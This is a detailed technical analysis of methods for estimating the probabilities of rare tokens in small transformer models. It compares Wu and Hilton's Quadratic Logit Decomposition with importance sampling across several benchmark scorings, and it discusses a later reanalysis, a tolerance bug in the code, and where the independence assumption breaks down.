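For a given target token, Wu and Hilton proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on n inputs from the input distribution, record the final activations and whiten them.
2. Find the shortest accepting vector for the target token, and let d be the vector of length one that points the same way.
3. Split each whitened activation u into a·d + b. The number a = u·d measures how far the activation goes along d, and the remainder b is a vector perpendicular to d that contains everything else.
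4. Combine every a with every b, which gives n² artificial activations.
5. Return the fraction of the n² artificial activations that lie in the acceptance region.

Of the n² pairs, n take both parts from the same input, so they are the real activations. Naive sampling counts only those. The other pairs generally don't match any input that anyone has run or could easily find. Wu and Hilton's conference slides describe activation extrapolation as "non-constructive" because it estimates a probability without providing an input that triggers the output.

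With n = 65,536 there are about 4.3 billion pairs, so the smallest nonzero estimate is 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, a little below the rarest targets in the test (10⁻⁹).

### One interval per remainder

Checking every pair separately would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ logit calculations per target token, since each artificial activation has 48,262 logits. This is unnecessary because the acceptance region is convex. If we hold one remainder b fixed and vary a, the artificial activation moves along a line parallel to d. A line crosses a convex region at most once, so the values of a for which the target token has the largest logit form a single interval, which may be empty.

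The ends of the interval come from comparing the target with each rival in turn. Let Lᵢ be the target's lead over rival i on the input that supplied b, and let a₀ be that input's own value of a. Replacing a₀ with a changes the lead to

Lᵢ + (a − a₀)(d·gᵢ),

where gᵢ is the vector defined earlier for rival i's half-space. If d·gᵢ is positive, the target beats rival i only when a is above a certain value. If it is negative, a has to be below a certain value. If it is zero, a makes no difference to that comparison. The lower end of the interval is the highest of the lower limits, and the upper end is the lowest of the upper limits. If the lower end is above the upper end, no value of a makes the target win with this remainder.

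The algorithm then counts how many of the n recorded values of a fall inside the interval. It sorts those values once, and for each remainder it finds the interval's two ends in the sorted list by binary search, which takes about 16 steps per end. The estimate is the sum of the counts for all the remainders, divided by n². Each target token takes about 3.2 billion comparisons between the target and a rival, instead of 2 × 10¹⁴ logit calculations, and the work grows almost in proportion to n.

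### An example with four inputs

Suppose that whitened activations have only two dimensions, so the remainder b is also a single number. There are three rivals:

- The target beats X when a − 2b > 1.
- The target beats Y when a + 0.5b > 1.
- The target beats Z when a − b < 2. Z's logit rises faster than the target's along d, so Z wins if a is too large.

The acceptance region's closest point to the origin is a = 1, b = 0, so d points along the a axis, as step 2 requires. Across the four inputs in the table, a and b each have mean zero and variance one, and they are uncorrelated.

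| Input | a | b | Values of a that win with this b | Recorded values of a in that interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 | 0.45 | 1.89 to 2.45 | None |
| 2 | 0.45 | −1.34 | None | None |
| 3 | −0.45 | 1.34 | None | None |
| 4 | −1.34 | −0.45 | 1.22 to 1.55 | 1.34 |

With input 4's remainder, the target beats X if a is above 0.11, Y if a is above 1.22, and Z if a is below 1.55. Input 1 has a = 1.34, which satisfies all three conditions. With input 2's remainder, the target beats Y only if a is above 1.67 and Z only if a is below 0.66, so no value of a lets it beat both.

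One of the 16 pairs is in the acceptance region, so QLD's estimate is 1/16, or about 6%. Naive sampling would give an estimate of zero, because the target isn't the top output on any of the four inputs. Input 1 has a large enough component along d, but its remainder favours X. Input 4 has a suitable remainder, but its component along d points the wrong way.

### What the method assumes

The word "quadratic" in the method's name refers to the n² artificial activations. Hilton calls this a "quadratic blow-up" in the number of samples, which the sorting step makes computationally manageable. The name includes "logit" because splitting the final activation into two parts also splits every logit into two parts.

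Wu describes the fitted distribution as the sum of two independent discrete random variables. One takes the n recorded values of a, and the other takes the n recorded remainders, each with probability 1/n. QLD therefore makes no assumption about the shape of either part's distribution. If the recorded values of a are lopsided or clustered, so are those in the artificial activations. QLD also keeps each remainder whole, which preserves any relationships among its 511 dimensions.

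Only step 2 uses the Gaussian assumption, to justify treating the nearest accepting point as the most likely one. If the activations are far from Gaussian, d may be a poor direction. But the estimate itself does not include a Gaussian tail, unlike the one in plain GLD.

The drawback is that neither part can take a value that the sample does not contain. Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a Gaussian to one of the two parts, using its sample mean and covariance. That version can give a positive estimate even when all n² artificial activations are far from the acceptance region. According to Wu, it performed worse than standard QLD, though he gives no figures. If he is right, the Gaussian fit added more error than it removed by avoiding zero estimates. Consistent with this, Hilton recalls that the main benefit of the Gaussian model they used before QLD was that it let them split the logits into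 two pieces.

Wu points out that one could also split the activations into more than two parts. With k parts, n inputs give nᵏ artificial activations, so three parts would give 2.8 × 10¹⁴ from the same batch. He and Hilton used only two parts, one of them one-dimensional, because the sorting step works only when a is a single number. If both parts had many dimensions, the algorithm would have to check all n² pairs. A third part would also need another independence assumption.

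### The presumption of independence

QLD combines parts from different inputs as if a and b were independent, although there is no proof that they are. The justification is a general principle for making estimates without proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) write that if we have estimates for the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how the two are related, we should estimate the probability of both as Pr(A) × Pr(B), and revise this if we later notice a connection. They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the principle in essentially this form in 2012. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that Tao used it to give a heuristic justification of the ABC conjecture in number theory.

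The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives a reasonable first estimate of about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. But the two events are related, since if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd and so more likely to be prime. Correcting for all the known relationships of this kind raises the estimate by about 30%.

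The same reasoning predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues use this case to separate two reasons why an estimate may be wrong. One is chance, which the estimated probabilities already allow for. The other is a connection between the events that someone may notice later, which the probabilities don't allow for. For consecutive numbers, the argument wrongly predicts infinitely many pairs of primes with probability 1.

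The error can be enormous when an estimate multiplies many probabilities. Wu gives the example of counting valid Sudoku grids. A grid can be filled with digits in 9⁸¹ ways, and each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes must contain every digit once. Treating these 27 conditions as independent gives about 3 × 10⁻⁵ valid grids, even though valid grids exist. Starting from the grids whose nine boxes are correct and treating the 18 row and column conditions as independent among them gives about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

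QLD applies the presumption of independence only once, between a and b. Whitening removes any correlation between them, which is the only relationship the algorithm measures, and the algorithm presumes there is no other. Both sources of error that Christiano and colleagues describe apply here. Recording more activations reduces the error due to chance, but not the error due to an overlooked relationship between a and b.

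QLD only partly fits the kind of reasoning they had in mind. They contrast arguments from the structure of a problem with running experiments, while QLD gets the distributions of a and b from a sample of inputs. Wu calls activation extrapolation a hybrid of the two approaches. QLD also has some information about how a and b are related, because the n real activations show which values occur together, but the algorithm uses this information only to remove correlations.

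### How much a split saves

Swapping parts helps only if both parts contribute to making the target win. To show this, Wu and Hilton use a simplified case in which a and b are both single numbers, drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. The target wins when

αa + √(1 − α²)·b > T,

where α is between 0 and 1 and sets how much a matters compared with b. The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so the left-hand side is also a standard Gaussian. The probability that the target wins is therefore p = Φ(−T), whatever α is.

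We can work out roughly how many inputs QLD needs before any of its n² pairs is a win:

1. The tail probability Φ(−z) shrinks roughly like exp(−z²/2), so T is about √(2 ln(1/p)).
2. The largest of n draws from a standard Gaussian is close to the value that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n. By the same approximation, this is about √(2 ln n).
3. QLD can pair the largest a with the largest b, even though they almost always come from different inputs. The left-hand side then reaches about s·√(2 ln n), where s = α + √(1 − α²).
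4. For this to be at least T, s² ln n has to be at least ln(1/p). So n has to be at least about p^(−1/s²).

Naive sampling can only combine values of a and b from the same input. The largest value of the left-hand side among n inputs is then about √(2 ln n), so naive sampling needs about 1/p inputs.

The table shows the formula's results for different weights. Swapping the weights of a and b doesn't change the results. Wu and Hilton discuss the cases with no split, with weights of 1 to 2, and with equal weights.

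| Weights of a and b | s² | Inputs needed when p = 10⁻⁹ | Smallest p within reach of 65,536 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 (no split) | 1 | 10⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 to 10 | 1.20 | 3 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 to 5 | 1.38 | 3 × 10⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 to 3 | 1.6 | 4 × 10⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 to 2 | 1.8 | 10⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 to 1 (even split) | 2 | 3 × 10⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

QLD needs as many inputs as naive sampling when there is no split, but only about the square root of that number when the split is even. With a moderately uneven split, at weights of 1 to 3, QLD needs about 2,400 times fewer inputs than naive sampling for a target with probability 10⁻⁹, though this is still more than the budget allows.

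### Why n² pairs are not n² samples

These figures are somewhat optimistic because the pairs are not independent. Each recorded value of a appears in 65,536 pairs, so a single unusually large value may produce many wins. If none of the recorded values is large enough, there are no wins.

With an even split and a target probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion pairs contain about 4.3 wins on average. The chance of getting no wins, and so an estimate of zero, is about 43%, because that is the chance that the largest a and the largest b together fall short of the threshold. If the pairs were independent samples, it would be only about 1.4%. When there are any wins, there are about 7.6 on average, so the typical positive estimate is too high. The estimates still average out to the right value over many batches of inputs.

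The formula's estimate of 3 × 10⁴ inputs for this case is therefore too low in practice. With that many inputs, the expected number of wins is only one, and most batches would have none. The formula captures how the requirement grows as p shrinks, but it leaves out factors that matter when the budget is this close to the requirement. The square of the budget exceeds 10⁹, but that is enough for the rarest tokens only under nearly ideal conditions.

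### Choosing a direction that gives an even split

In the real problem, a has one dimension and b has 511. Wu and Hilton expected b to matter far more than a for most choices of d, so they looked for an especially important direction. Suppose, for example, that the model outputs the target when a weighted sum of all 512 whitened coordinates exceeds a threshold, and that we choose d without regard to the weights. Then α² will be about 1/512 on average. With that value, the formula gives about 2 × 10⁸ inputs for a target with probability 10⁻⁹, only five times fewer than naive sampling needs. An even split between a and b requires α² = 1/2, which is 256 times the average.

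Choosing the shortest accepting vector as d can cause the opposite problem, where the remainder has too little effect on whether the target wins. If only one other token seriously competes with the target, the acceptance region is a half-space, and the shortest accepting vector is perpendicular to its boundary. Whether the target wins then depends only on a. If a recorded a is large enough, the target wins with all n remainders, so QLD returns exactly the same estimate as naive sampling. Each of Wu and Hilton's three simplified cases has a single boundary, so their own rule for choosing d would make the outcome depend only on a in all three.

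When there are several rivals, the remainder also matters, but a must still be large. By the argument for the Gaussian ceiling, every activation in the acceptance region has a ≥ β, where β is the length of the shortest accepting vector. QLD therefore returns zero unless at least one recorded activation extends at least β standard deviations along d. This is true for any distribution of activations, but only approximately if the projection routine has not found the exact nearest point.

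In the earlier example with two rivals, the target wins when u₁ < −3 and u₂ < −4, and β is 5. If the activations are Gaussian, only about one input in 3.5 million has a ≥ 5. The chance of finding even one among 65,536 inputs is about 2%, so QLD would almost always return zero.

Pointing d along the negative u₁ axis would work much better in this example. The target then has the largest logit when a > 3 and the remainder is beyond 4 in the negative u₂ direction. A batch of 65,536 inputs should contain about 88 large enough values of a and about two suitable remainders, which gives about an 88% chance of a positive estimate. This direction is easy to spot because each condition involves only one coordinate. With 48,261 other tokens whose leads over the target are related to one another, there may be no obvious choice. The shortest accepting vector presumably did at least as well on real activations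 as the alternatives that Wu and Hilton tried.

The largest of 65,536 Gaussian values of a is usually a little over 4, so QLD would give a positive estimate for a target with probability 10⁻⁹ only if β were no more than about 4.3. About one input in 100,000 goes that far along d, so for the probability to be 10⁻⁹, the remainder would have to be suitable in only about one in 10,000 of those. Tokens with one dominant rival would not meet this condition, because their β would be about 6. QLD can do better if real activations go far along d more often than Gaussian ones would, since it uses the recorded values of a directly.

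## How the fits scored against importance sampling

Wu and Hilton concluded that importance sampling outperforms activation extrapolation and that both outperform naive sampling. The table shows the Itakura–Saito loss averaged over the eight input distributions, and lower is better. The constant guess gives every target token of a distribution the same estimate, chosen to minimize the loss.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
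|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

All of these scores include the fitted correction, which can multiply a method's estimates by any factor. At the best factor, the average of p/q is 1, so the loss reduces to the average of ln(q/p), the logarithm of the ratio of the estimate to the truth. A loss of 1.70 therefore means that the corrected estimates are about 5.5 times too high on a geometric average. By this measure, the constant guess is 12 to 14 times too high, QLD 5 to 9 times, ITGIS 4 to 7 times and MHIS 4 to 5 times. The best fit overestimates because the loss penalizes underestimates more.

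GLD is barely better than the constant guess. ARC treats the constant guess as the performance of naive sampling, because naive sampling would return zero for nearly every target and the correction would turn every zero into the same number. This slightly underestimates naive sampling, because a token with probability 10⁻⁵ has about a 48% chance of being the model's output at least once in 65,536 inputs. If the targets were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 6% of them would be output at least once, and the correction could give those tokens a higher estimate. That would lower the loss by about 0.14. GLD's advantage over the constant guess is 0.13, 0.09 and 0.14 on the three models, so GLD probably did no better than naive sampling would have done with the same correction.

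### Exceptions to the ranking

QLD beat both importance samplers in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. This was spanish on the one-layer model, where QLD scored 1.56, ITGIS 1.64 and MHIS 2.15. QLD lost to GLD on hex, camel and icl for the four-layer model and on camel for the two-layer model. In these four cases, QLD was at most 0.12 better than the constant guess.

The gap between QLD and the samplers varies a lot across distributions. On the one-layer model, QLD's average loss is 0.33 higher than ITGIS's, but camel and icl account for almost nine-tenths of this difference. On the other six distributions, QLD's average loss is only 0.05 higher, and its loss is lower than ITGIS's on three of them. On the four-layer model, the largest gap is on icl, where QLD's loss is 2.39 and MHIS's is 0.55, the lowest in the whole test.

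From the one-layer model to the four-layer model, the loss rose for QLD and ITGIS but not for MHIS. Wu and Hilton think that larger models are harder to approximate as linear functions and depend more on combinations of tokens, which would hurt ITGIS but not MHIS. They offer no such explanation for QLD. Three models are also too few to establish a trend with depth.

QLD also had a higher average loss than both importance sampling methods on the four distributions that Wu and Hilton held back during development, so its lower ranking does not seem to come from tuning on the test distributions. Averaged over the three models, its loss on those four was 1.91, against 1.50 for ITGIS and 1.53 for MHIS. On the four distributions used during development, it was 2.06, against 1.82 for ITGIS and 1.59 for MHIS.

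### The check with squared log error

The Itakura–Saito loss is asymmetric, so it could favour a method because its errors are in the direction the loss penalises less. To check this, Wu and Hilton also scored the methods by the squared difference between the natural logarithms of the estimate and the true probability, which gives the same penalty for overestimating by a given factor as for underestimating by that factor. They refitted the correction for the new loss but kept the importance samplers' settings.

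| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 6.47 | 6.87 | 6.98 |
| GLD | 5.77 | 6.12 | 6.33 |
| QLD | 3.82 | 4.94 | 4.98 |
| ITGIS | 2.22 | 3.23 | 4.04 |
| MHIS | 3.29 | 3.16 | 2.81 |

Exponentiating the square root of each score gives a typical error factor. On the one-layer model, QLD is off by a factor of about 7 and ITGIS by about 4.4. On the four-layer model, QLD is off by about 9.3, ITGIS by 7.5 and MHIS by 5.3.

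The order of the methods is nearly the same as before, but QLD loses its only win. On spanish with the one-layer model, QLD now scores 2.97 against 2.12 for ITGIS. GLD beats QLD in five combinations instead of four, and the new one is hex on the two-layer model. The asymmetry of the original loss therefore does not explain why the fits did worse than importance sampling.

### Differences in budget and tuning

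The nominal budget was 65,536 model calls per estimate, but the methods used different amounts of compute. MHIS used 98,304 inputs, a third of them for burn-in, the early part of the random walk that the method discards. Both importance samplers also need backward passes through the model to compute gradients, while GLD and QLD need only forward passes.

Each sampler also has a temperature that controls how strongly it favours inputs with a high target logit. Wu and Hilton tried nine temperatures between 0.2 and 5 and kept the one with the lowest loss on 100 tokens whose probabilities lay between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. They tuned the temperature separately for each sampler, model and distribution, 48 combinations in all.

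Tokens in that range are common enough to measure by ordinary sampling, so this tuning would also be possible in practice. But the best temperature for a token with probability 10⁻⁴ may not be the best for one with probability 10⁻⁸. Wu and Hilton expect that more tuning, for example on rarer tokens, would moderately improve the samplers. For ITGIS on hex with four layers, the best temperature in the search was 5, the highest value tried, so a higher one might have worked better.

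ARC says that other samplers might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS, such as Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, which builds many inputs token by token and repeatedly copies the most promising ones. The researchers did not implement these methods because they were more interested in activation extrapolation. The 2024 scores therefore probably understate what importance sampling can do with the fitted correction.

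### A correction fitted to the true probabilities

The correction replaces a method's raw estimate x with axᶜ + b. The constant a rescales every estimate, c stretches or compresses the differences between them on a logarithmic scale, and b sets a floor. Wu and Hilton fit the constants separately for each method and input distribution. For GLD, they fit a different formula with four constants in the same way.

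The floor matters most for the importance samplers, because it turns their zero estimates into usable ones. Suppose a sampler finds no winning input for 100 of its target tokens, whose true probabilities average 2 × 10⁻⁸. The fitted b will then tend to be near 2 × 10⁻⁸. A token in this group with a true probability of 10⁻⁸ gets an estimate of twice the true value, for a loss of 0.19. Without the correction, the loss would be infinite. The sampling shows only that the token is hard to trigger, and the rest of the estimate comes from the known probabilities of other tokens.

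QLD also benefits. If its estimates are all too high by roughly the same factor, *a* corrects them, and if the overestimates grow as tokens get rarer, *c* can correct part of that growth.

Wu and Hilton use leave-one-out cross-validation to avoid scoring a token with constants fitted to it. They set aside one of the 256 tokens, fit the constants on the other 255, and score the corrected estimate for the token they set aside. They repeat this for every token and average the losses.

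Leave-one-out validation guards against overfitting. GLD's formula gives a constant guess when a is zero, so it could never score worse than the constant guess on the tokens used to fit it. Under leave-one-out validation, it scored worse twice, on caps with two layers and on english with four. But there was little risk of overfitting, because each fit had only three or four constants and usually 256 tokens.

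Even with leave-one-out validation, each score depends on the true probabilities of up to 255 other tokens from the same model and distribution, which took 4.3 billion model runs to measure. Wu and Hilton chose only targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and the fit learns this range too. Someone estimating how often a new model produces a rare output would have neither the probabilities nor the range. Parulekar and Liu accept that grading an estimator requires true probabilities, but argue that using them to change its outputs before grading is a stronger requirement.

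### Scoring the raw estimates

To score the methods without a correction, Parulekar and Liu needed a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. Their Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss, for a true probability p and an estimate q, is

p^(α−2) × ∫ₚ^q (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The integral adds up the distance between t and the true probability p for every t between p and the estimate, with more weight on small values of t. The factor in front of the integral makes the loss nearly the same for common and rare tokens when their estimates are off by the same ratio. The parameter α controls the asymmetry, and the small number ε keeps the weight finite at zero. Like the Itakura–Saito loss, the SPB loss is a proper scoring rule, and the two are identical when α = 2 and ε = 0.

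At α = 1.5 the loss is close to symmetric. If we ignore ε, it simplifies to 2√r + 2/√r − 4, where r = q/p, which is the same for r and 1/r. Parulekar and Liu set ε to 3.5 × 10⁻¹² in this case. The table compares the loss for some errors on a single token.

| Error | Itakura–Saito loss | SPB loss at α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 times too high | 5.9 | 59 |
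| 1,000 times too low | 992 | About 59 |
| Zero, when the truth is 10⁻⁹ | Infinite | 30 |
| Zero, when the truth is 10⁻⁷ | Infinite | 334 |
| Zero, when the truth is 10⁻⁵ | Infinite | 3,377 |

Parulekar and Liu ran QLD, ITGIS and MHIS on the same benchmark and scored the raw estimates. The average losses at α = 1.5 were as follows.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
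| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |

QLD beat both samplers in 22 of the 24 combinations, reversing the 2024 ranking. The exceptions were icl on the one- and two-layer models, where ITGIS did better. At α = 2, which penalizes underestimates much more heavily, QLD beat both samplers in all 24. As in 2024, ITGIS did better than MHIS on the one-layer model and worse on the four-layer model. On the two-layer model, MHIS was slightly ahead in 2024, but ITGIS was slightly ahead at α = 1.5.

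### How accurate the raw estimates were

QLD's raw estimates were inaccurate, despite its lower losses. At α = 1.5, an average loss of 67 is what an estimator would get if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 1,300. The corresponding factors for the two- and four-layer models are about 800 and 650. Typical errors are smaller, because the worst tokens dominate the average, but they are still large. Parulekar and Liu report that QLD's errors are mainly overestimates and are largest for the rarest tokens.

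Guessing 10⁻⁷ for every target would have scored better than QLD or either sampler. No guess would be wrong by more than a factor of 100, so the loss on any token would be at most about 16, and it would average about 5 if the targets were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. QLD's lowest average loss in any of the 24 combinations was 17.5, and the lowest for either sampler was 26. The guess relies on knowing the range of the targets, as the fitted correction does, so most of the apparent accuracy in the 2024 scores depends on this knowledge. The methods themselves mainly help to indicate which tokens are more likely than others, and the 2024 scores show that QLD's estimates provide some of this information.

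Some of QLD's estimates for hex must also have been zero or far too low, because its average loss on hex at α = 2 was about 14,600 for the two-layer model and 6,700 for the four-layer model. Overestimates cannot produce losses this large, since even an estimate of 1 for a token with probability 10⁻⁹ gives a loss of only about 20. These two hex results account for most of QLD's average loss at α = 2 on the two larger models.

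### The tolerance error in the QLD code

Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in QLD's routine for finding the shortest accepting vector. The routine computes the margin by which the current point satisfies each half-space's inequality. This margin is negative if the point violates the inequality. The tolerance should allow margins slightly below zero, but the public code flagged every margin below a small positive number, so it treated points on a boundary or just inside it as violations. Since a projection puts the point on a boundary, the routine could keep selecting inequalities that the point already satisfied.

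The error affects only the direction along which QLD splits the activations, because the algorithm counts winning pairs in a separate step. Parulekar and Liu report that the repair improved QLD over the published numbers. After running the experiments, Wu and Hilton found a few minor bugs in how they handled the tolerance, but they say they don't expect these to have affected the results.

Parulekar and Liu tested the repair, so their report is stronger evidence than Wu and Hilton's expectation. It is harder to tell how much the repair matters, since the two papers' main scores use different losses. But the repair can't explain most of the reversal, because removing the correction hurt QLD's score far more than the repair helped it. At α = 2, which is nearly the Itakura–Saito loss, the repaired QLD scored 7.9 on the one-layer model without a correction, while the unrepaired version with a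 correction scored 1.70.

### Weighing the two comparisons

The two rankings differ mainly in how they treat zero estimates. The 2024 scores replace a zero with a reasonable value that doesn't come from the method itself, while the 2026 scores keep the zero and penalize it by an amount that depends on ε. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the samplers' losses fell steeply as ε grew, and their ranking against the other methods changed at the largest values.

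A zero from an importance sampler means that the search found no winning input. Few users would conclude that the event is impossible, so scoring the zero literally is too harsh. A simple alternative is to replace every zero with the same small number, chosen without using the true probabilities. For a token with probability 10⁻⁶, reporting 10⁻⁹ instead of zero would reduce the SPB loss at α = 1.5 from about 1,065 to 59. This change would narrow the gap between QLD and the samplers, but neither paper's main comparison uses it.

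Fitting the correction on more common tokens would partly answer the objection for GLD, but it would help the samplers less. The samplers should return zero less often on those tokens, so the tokens would provide little evidence about the right value of b.

The samplers' temperatures are another reason to be cautious about the 2026 ranking. Parulekar and Liu used temperatures that Wu and Hilton had tuned to minimize the Itakura–Saito loss on more common tokens. Temperatures chosen to avoid estimates of zero on rare tokens might have improved the samplers' raw scores.

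The comparisons support a narrower claim than the 2024 abstract makes. Importance sampling estimates token probabilities better than QLD does if the true probabilities of many similar tokens are available for calibration. Without calibration, QLD gives lower losses on this benchmark, but its estimates are too inaccurate to rely on. Later work has tended to repeat the abstract's claim without the calibration condition. For example, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, a post about estimating how often a model fails a pass/fail test, calls importance sampling the best-performing method in the 2024 study.

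### Noise in the reference values

Both comparisons use noisy counts as the reference, and the counts have a relative error of about 48% for a token with probability 10⁻⁹. Because of this noise, even a perfect estimator would have an average Itakura–Saito loss of about half the squared relative error, which is 0.12 at 10⁻⁹ and 0.01 at 10⁻⁸. This loss averages about 0.013 over targets spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

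The smallest gap between QLD and either sampler in the 2024 averages is 0.15, more than ten times as large as the noise. All the methods are also scored against the same reference values. The noise may change the order of two nearly tied methods on a single distribution, but it can't explain the overall ranking.

Noise in the reference run matters even less for the raw scores, where the losses are much larger. Parulekar and Liu grouped the targets by how often they won in that run. On the one-layer model, QLD's average loss at α = 1.5 was 139 for tokens with 5 to 19 wins, 73 for those with 50 to 199, and 14 for those with 2,000 or more. The reference error in the middle group is at most about 14%, so noise can't be the reason QLD did so much worse there than on the most common tokens.

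### Cost per token

QLD is much cheaper to run when there are many target tokens. Parulekar and Liu measured the median time per target on the two-layer model:

| Method | Seconds per target token | Floating-point operations |
|---|---|---|
| QLD | 1.3 | 3.3 × 10¹² |
| ITGIS | 72 | 2.3 × 10¹³ (forward passes only) |
| MHIS | 132 | 6.9 × 10¹³ |

QLD's times exclude recording the activations, which is done once for all the target tokens of a distribution. Recording should take less time than one ITGIS estimate, which runs the model on the same number of inputs and also computes gradients. For 256 tokens, QLD takes about six minutes plus the recording time, ITGIS about five hours, and MHIS more than nine hours.

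The 2024 comparison therefore gives the methods equal budgets only for a single token. For 256 tokens, ITGIS runs the model on 16.8 million inputs, while QLD uses the same 65,536 inputs for all of them. Naive sampling with 16.8 million inputs would produce about 168 wins for a token with probability 10⁻⁵ and about 17 for one with probability 10⁻⁶, enough to estimate both without any of these methods, but it would average fewer than two for a token with probability 10⁻⁷. QLD could also use the larger batch, and its performance improves with more samples, but it levels off before matching the importance samplers.

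## When uncorrelated parts are not independent

When Wu and Hilton ran QLD on many more than 65,536 inputs, its performance improved but then levelled off, still worse than the importance samplers. They conclude that the remaining error is bias, which arises because a and b are not independent. An uneven split between a and b also causes error, by making wins scarce, but that error should vanish in a large enough batch.

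### What more samples can fix

The claim about uneven splits holds for any fixed direction d. Let p* be the probability that the target wins when a comes from one random input and b from another. Of the n² pairs, n are real activations, each of which wins with the true probability p. The other pairs each win with probability p*. The expected estimate is therefore

(1 − 1/n)·p* + p/n.

The second term is usually negligible at n = 65,536, so QLD effectively estimates p* rather than p. If a and b are independent, p* equals p, and a large enough batch gives the right answer no matter how uneven the split is. If they are dependent, p* differs from p, and a larger batch only brings the estimate closer to p*.

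The observed plateau is harder to assess because Wu and Hilton report it in one sentence, without the number of inputs or the loss at which QLD levelled off. A target with probability 10⁻⁹ and one dominant rival needs about a billion inputs. Storing that many activations would take about two terabytes, so they probably used far fewer, and some of the remaining loss could come from scarce wins. But then the loss should have kept falling as they added inputs, because even with no useful split, a batch 16 times larger reaches targets 16 times rarer.

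If Wu and Hilton measured performance in their usual way, the plateau remains even after the fitted correction, which removes any bias that multiplies every token's estimate by the same factor. The remaining error must then differ from token to token.

Parulekar and Liu provide separate evidence that QLD's errors are systematic. They ran QLD five times on each of 264 target tokens. The typical standard deviation between runs on the same token was at most 0.04 powers of ten, or about 10%. The average error varied between tokens by 0.6 to 1.8 powers of ten, a factor of 4 to 63. If scarce wins were the main problem, fresh batches would give very different estimates for the same token. However, when reporting how much compute they used, they describe one stored pool of activations per model and distribution. If all five runs used the same pool, only the random search for d differed between them,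 and their close agreement is weak evidence that sampling noise is small.

### Two kinds of dependence that whitening misses

Whitening makes the average product of a with any component of b zero. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, a 2025 paper on training networks that break activations into interpretable features, calls this "second-order independence". If the activations were jointly Gaussian, being uncorrelated would make a and b independent. But Wu reports that the activations were highly non-Gaussian, especially for input distributions with few possible inputs.

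Suppose first that the model outputs the target only when a and b are both large. Each is large on one input in 1,000, but never on the same input, so the true probability is zero. A batch of 65,536 inputs contains about 66 large values of a and 66 of b. QLD pairs every a with every b, so both values are large in about 4,300 of its 4.3 billion pairs, and it estimates a probability of 10⁻⁶.

The batch contains almost no sign of the problem. The correlation between the two events is −0.001, well within the range of about ±0.004 that chance alone typically produces. Looking for inputs with both parts large would not help much either, since independence predicts only 0.07 of them. Rejecting independence at the usual 5% level would take about three million inputs, none with both parts large. QLD's estimate also looks more trustworthy as the batch grows, since its relative standard deviation falls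 from about 17% with 65,536 inputs to about 0.6% with 65 million.

Now suppose that a and b are both far from zero on the same one input in 100,000, with independent random signs, and that the target wins when both are large and positive. This happens on a quarter of those inputs, so the true probability is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. Each part is large and positive on one input in 200,000, so p* is 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is 100,000 times too low. The correlation is exactly zero because the positive and negative products of a and b cancel.

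About 15% of batches would contain an input on which this target actually wins. In those batches, naive sampling would give an estimate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, about six times too high. QLD would usually count only that one win among its n² pairs and give 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 10,000 times too low. The squares of a and b are strongly correlated in this example, so comparing the sizes of a and b would reveal the dependence, but only in the roughly half of batches that contain at least one of the unusual inputs.

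### Activations off the surface, and the choice of direction

LayerNorm confines real activations to a curved surface, so combining parts from two inputs generally produces a point off that surface. Parulekar and Liu describe the gap between continuous activations and real inputs as a fundamental limitation of activation-space methods, including QLD. The surface constraint is a form of dependence between a and b, not a separate explanation for the plateau. If a and b were independent, any value of a could occur with any value of b, so recombining them would never leave the surface.

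The effect can be small. Suppose that activations are spread evenly over a sphere of radius √512 around the origin, and that the target wins when an activation points close enough to d, which on the sphere means a > 5. An activation on the sphere with a large a has a slightly shorter b, since the squares of their lengths add up to 512. QLD combines the large a with a b of ordinary length, so the result points less directly along d, and a has to exceed about 5.12 for the target to win. This makes p* about half of p, so the estimate is too low. Activations in the three transformers are much less evenly spread, so the effect could be larger there.

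The choice of d matters more. If a and b are dependent, p* changes with the direction, and a different direction might have less bias. If Wu and Hilton compared their candidate directions at the standard budget, they may have favoured directions that produce wins quickly rather than those with less bias. The plateau also probably comes from the unrepaired search for d, so Parulekar and Liu's repair might lower it. The plateau is therefore good evidence of dependence along the directions that Wu and Hilton used, but other splits might have less dependence.

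### How far the estimates are too high

Parulekar and Liu plotted each token's estimate against its true probability. They describe QLD's estimates as too high overall, most of all for the rarest tokens. To give a sense of scale, the table converts their average losses at α = 1.5 into the factor by which every estimate in a group would have to be too high to produce the same loss.

| True probability | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
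|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 5,100 | 3,100 | 2,500 |
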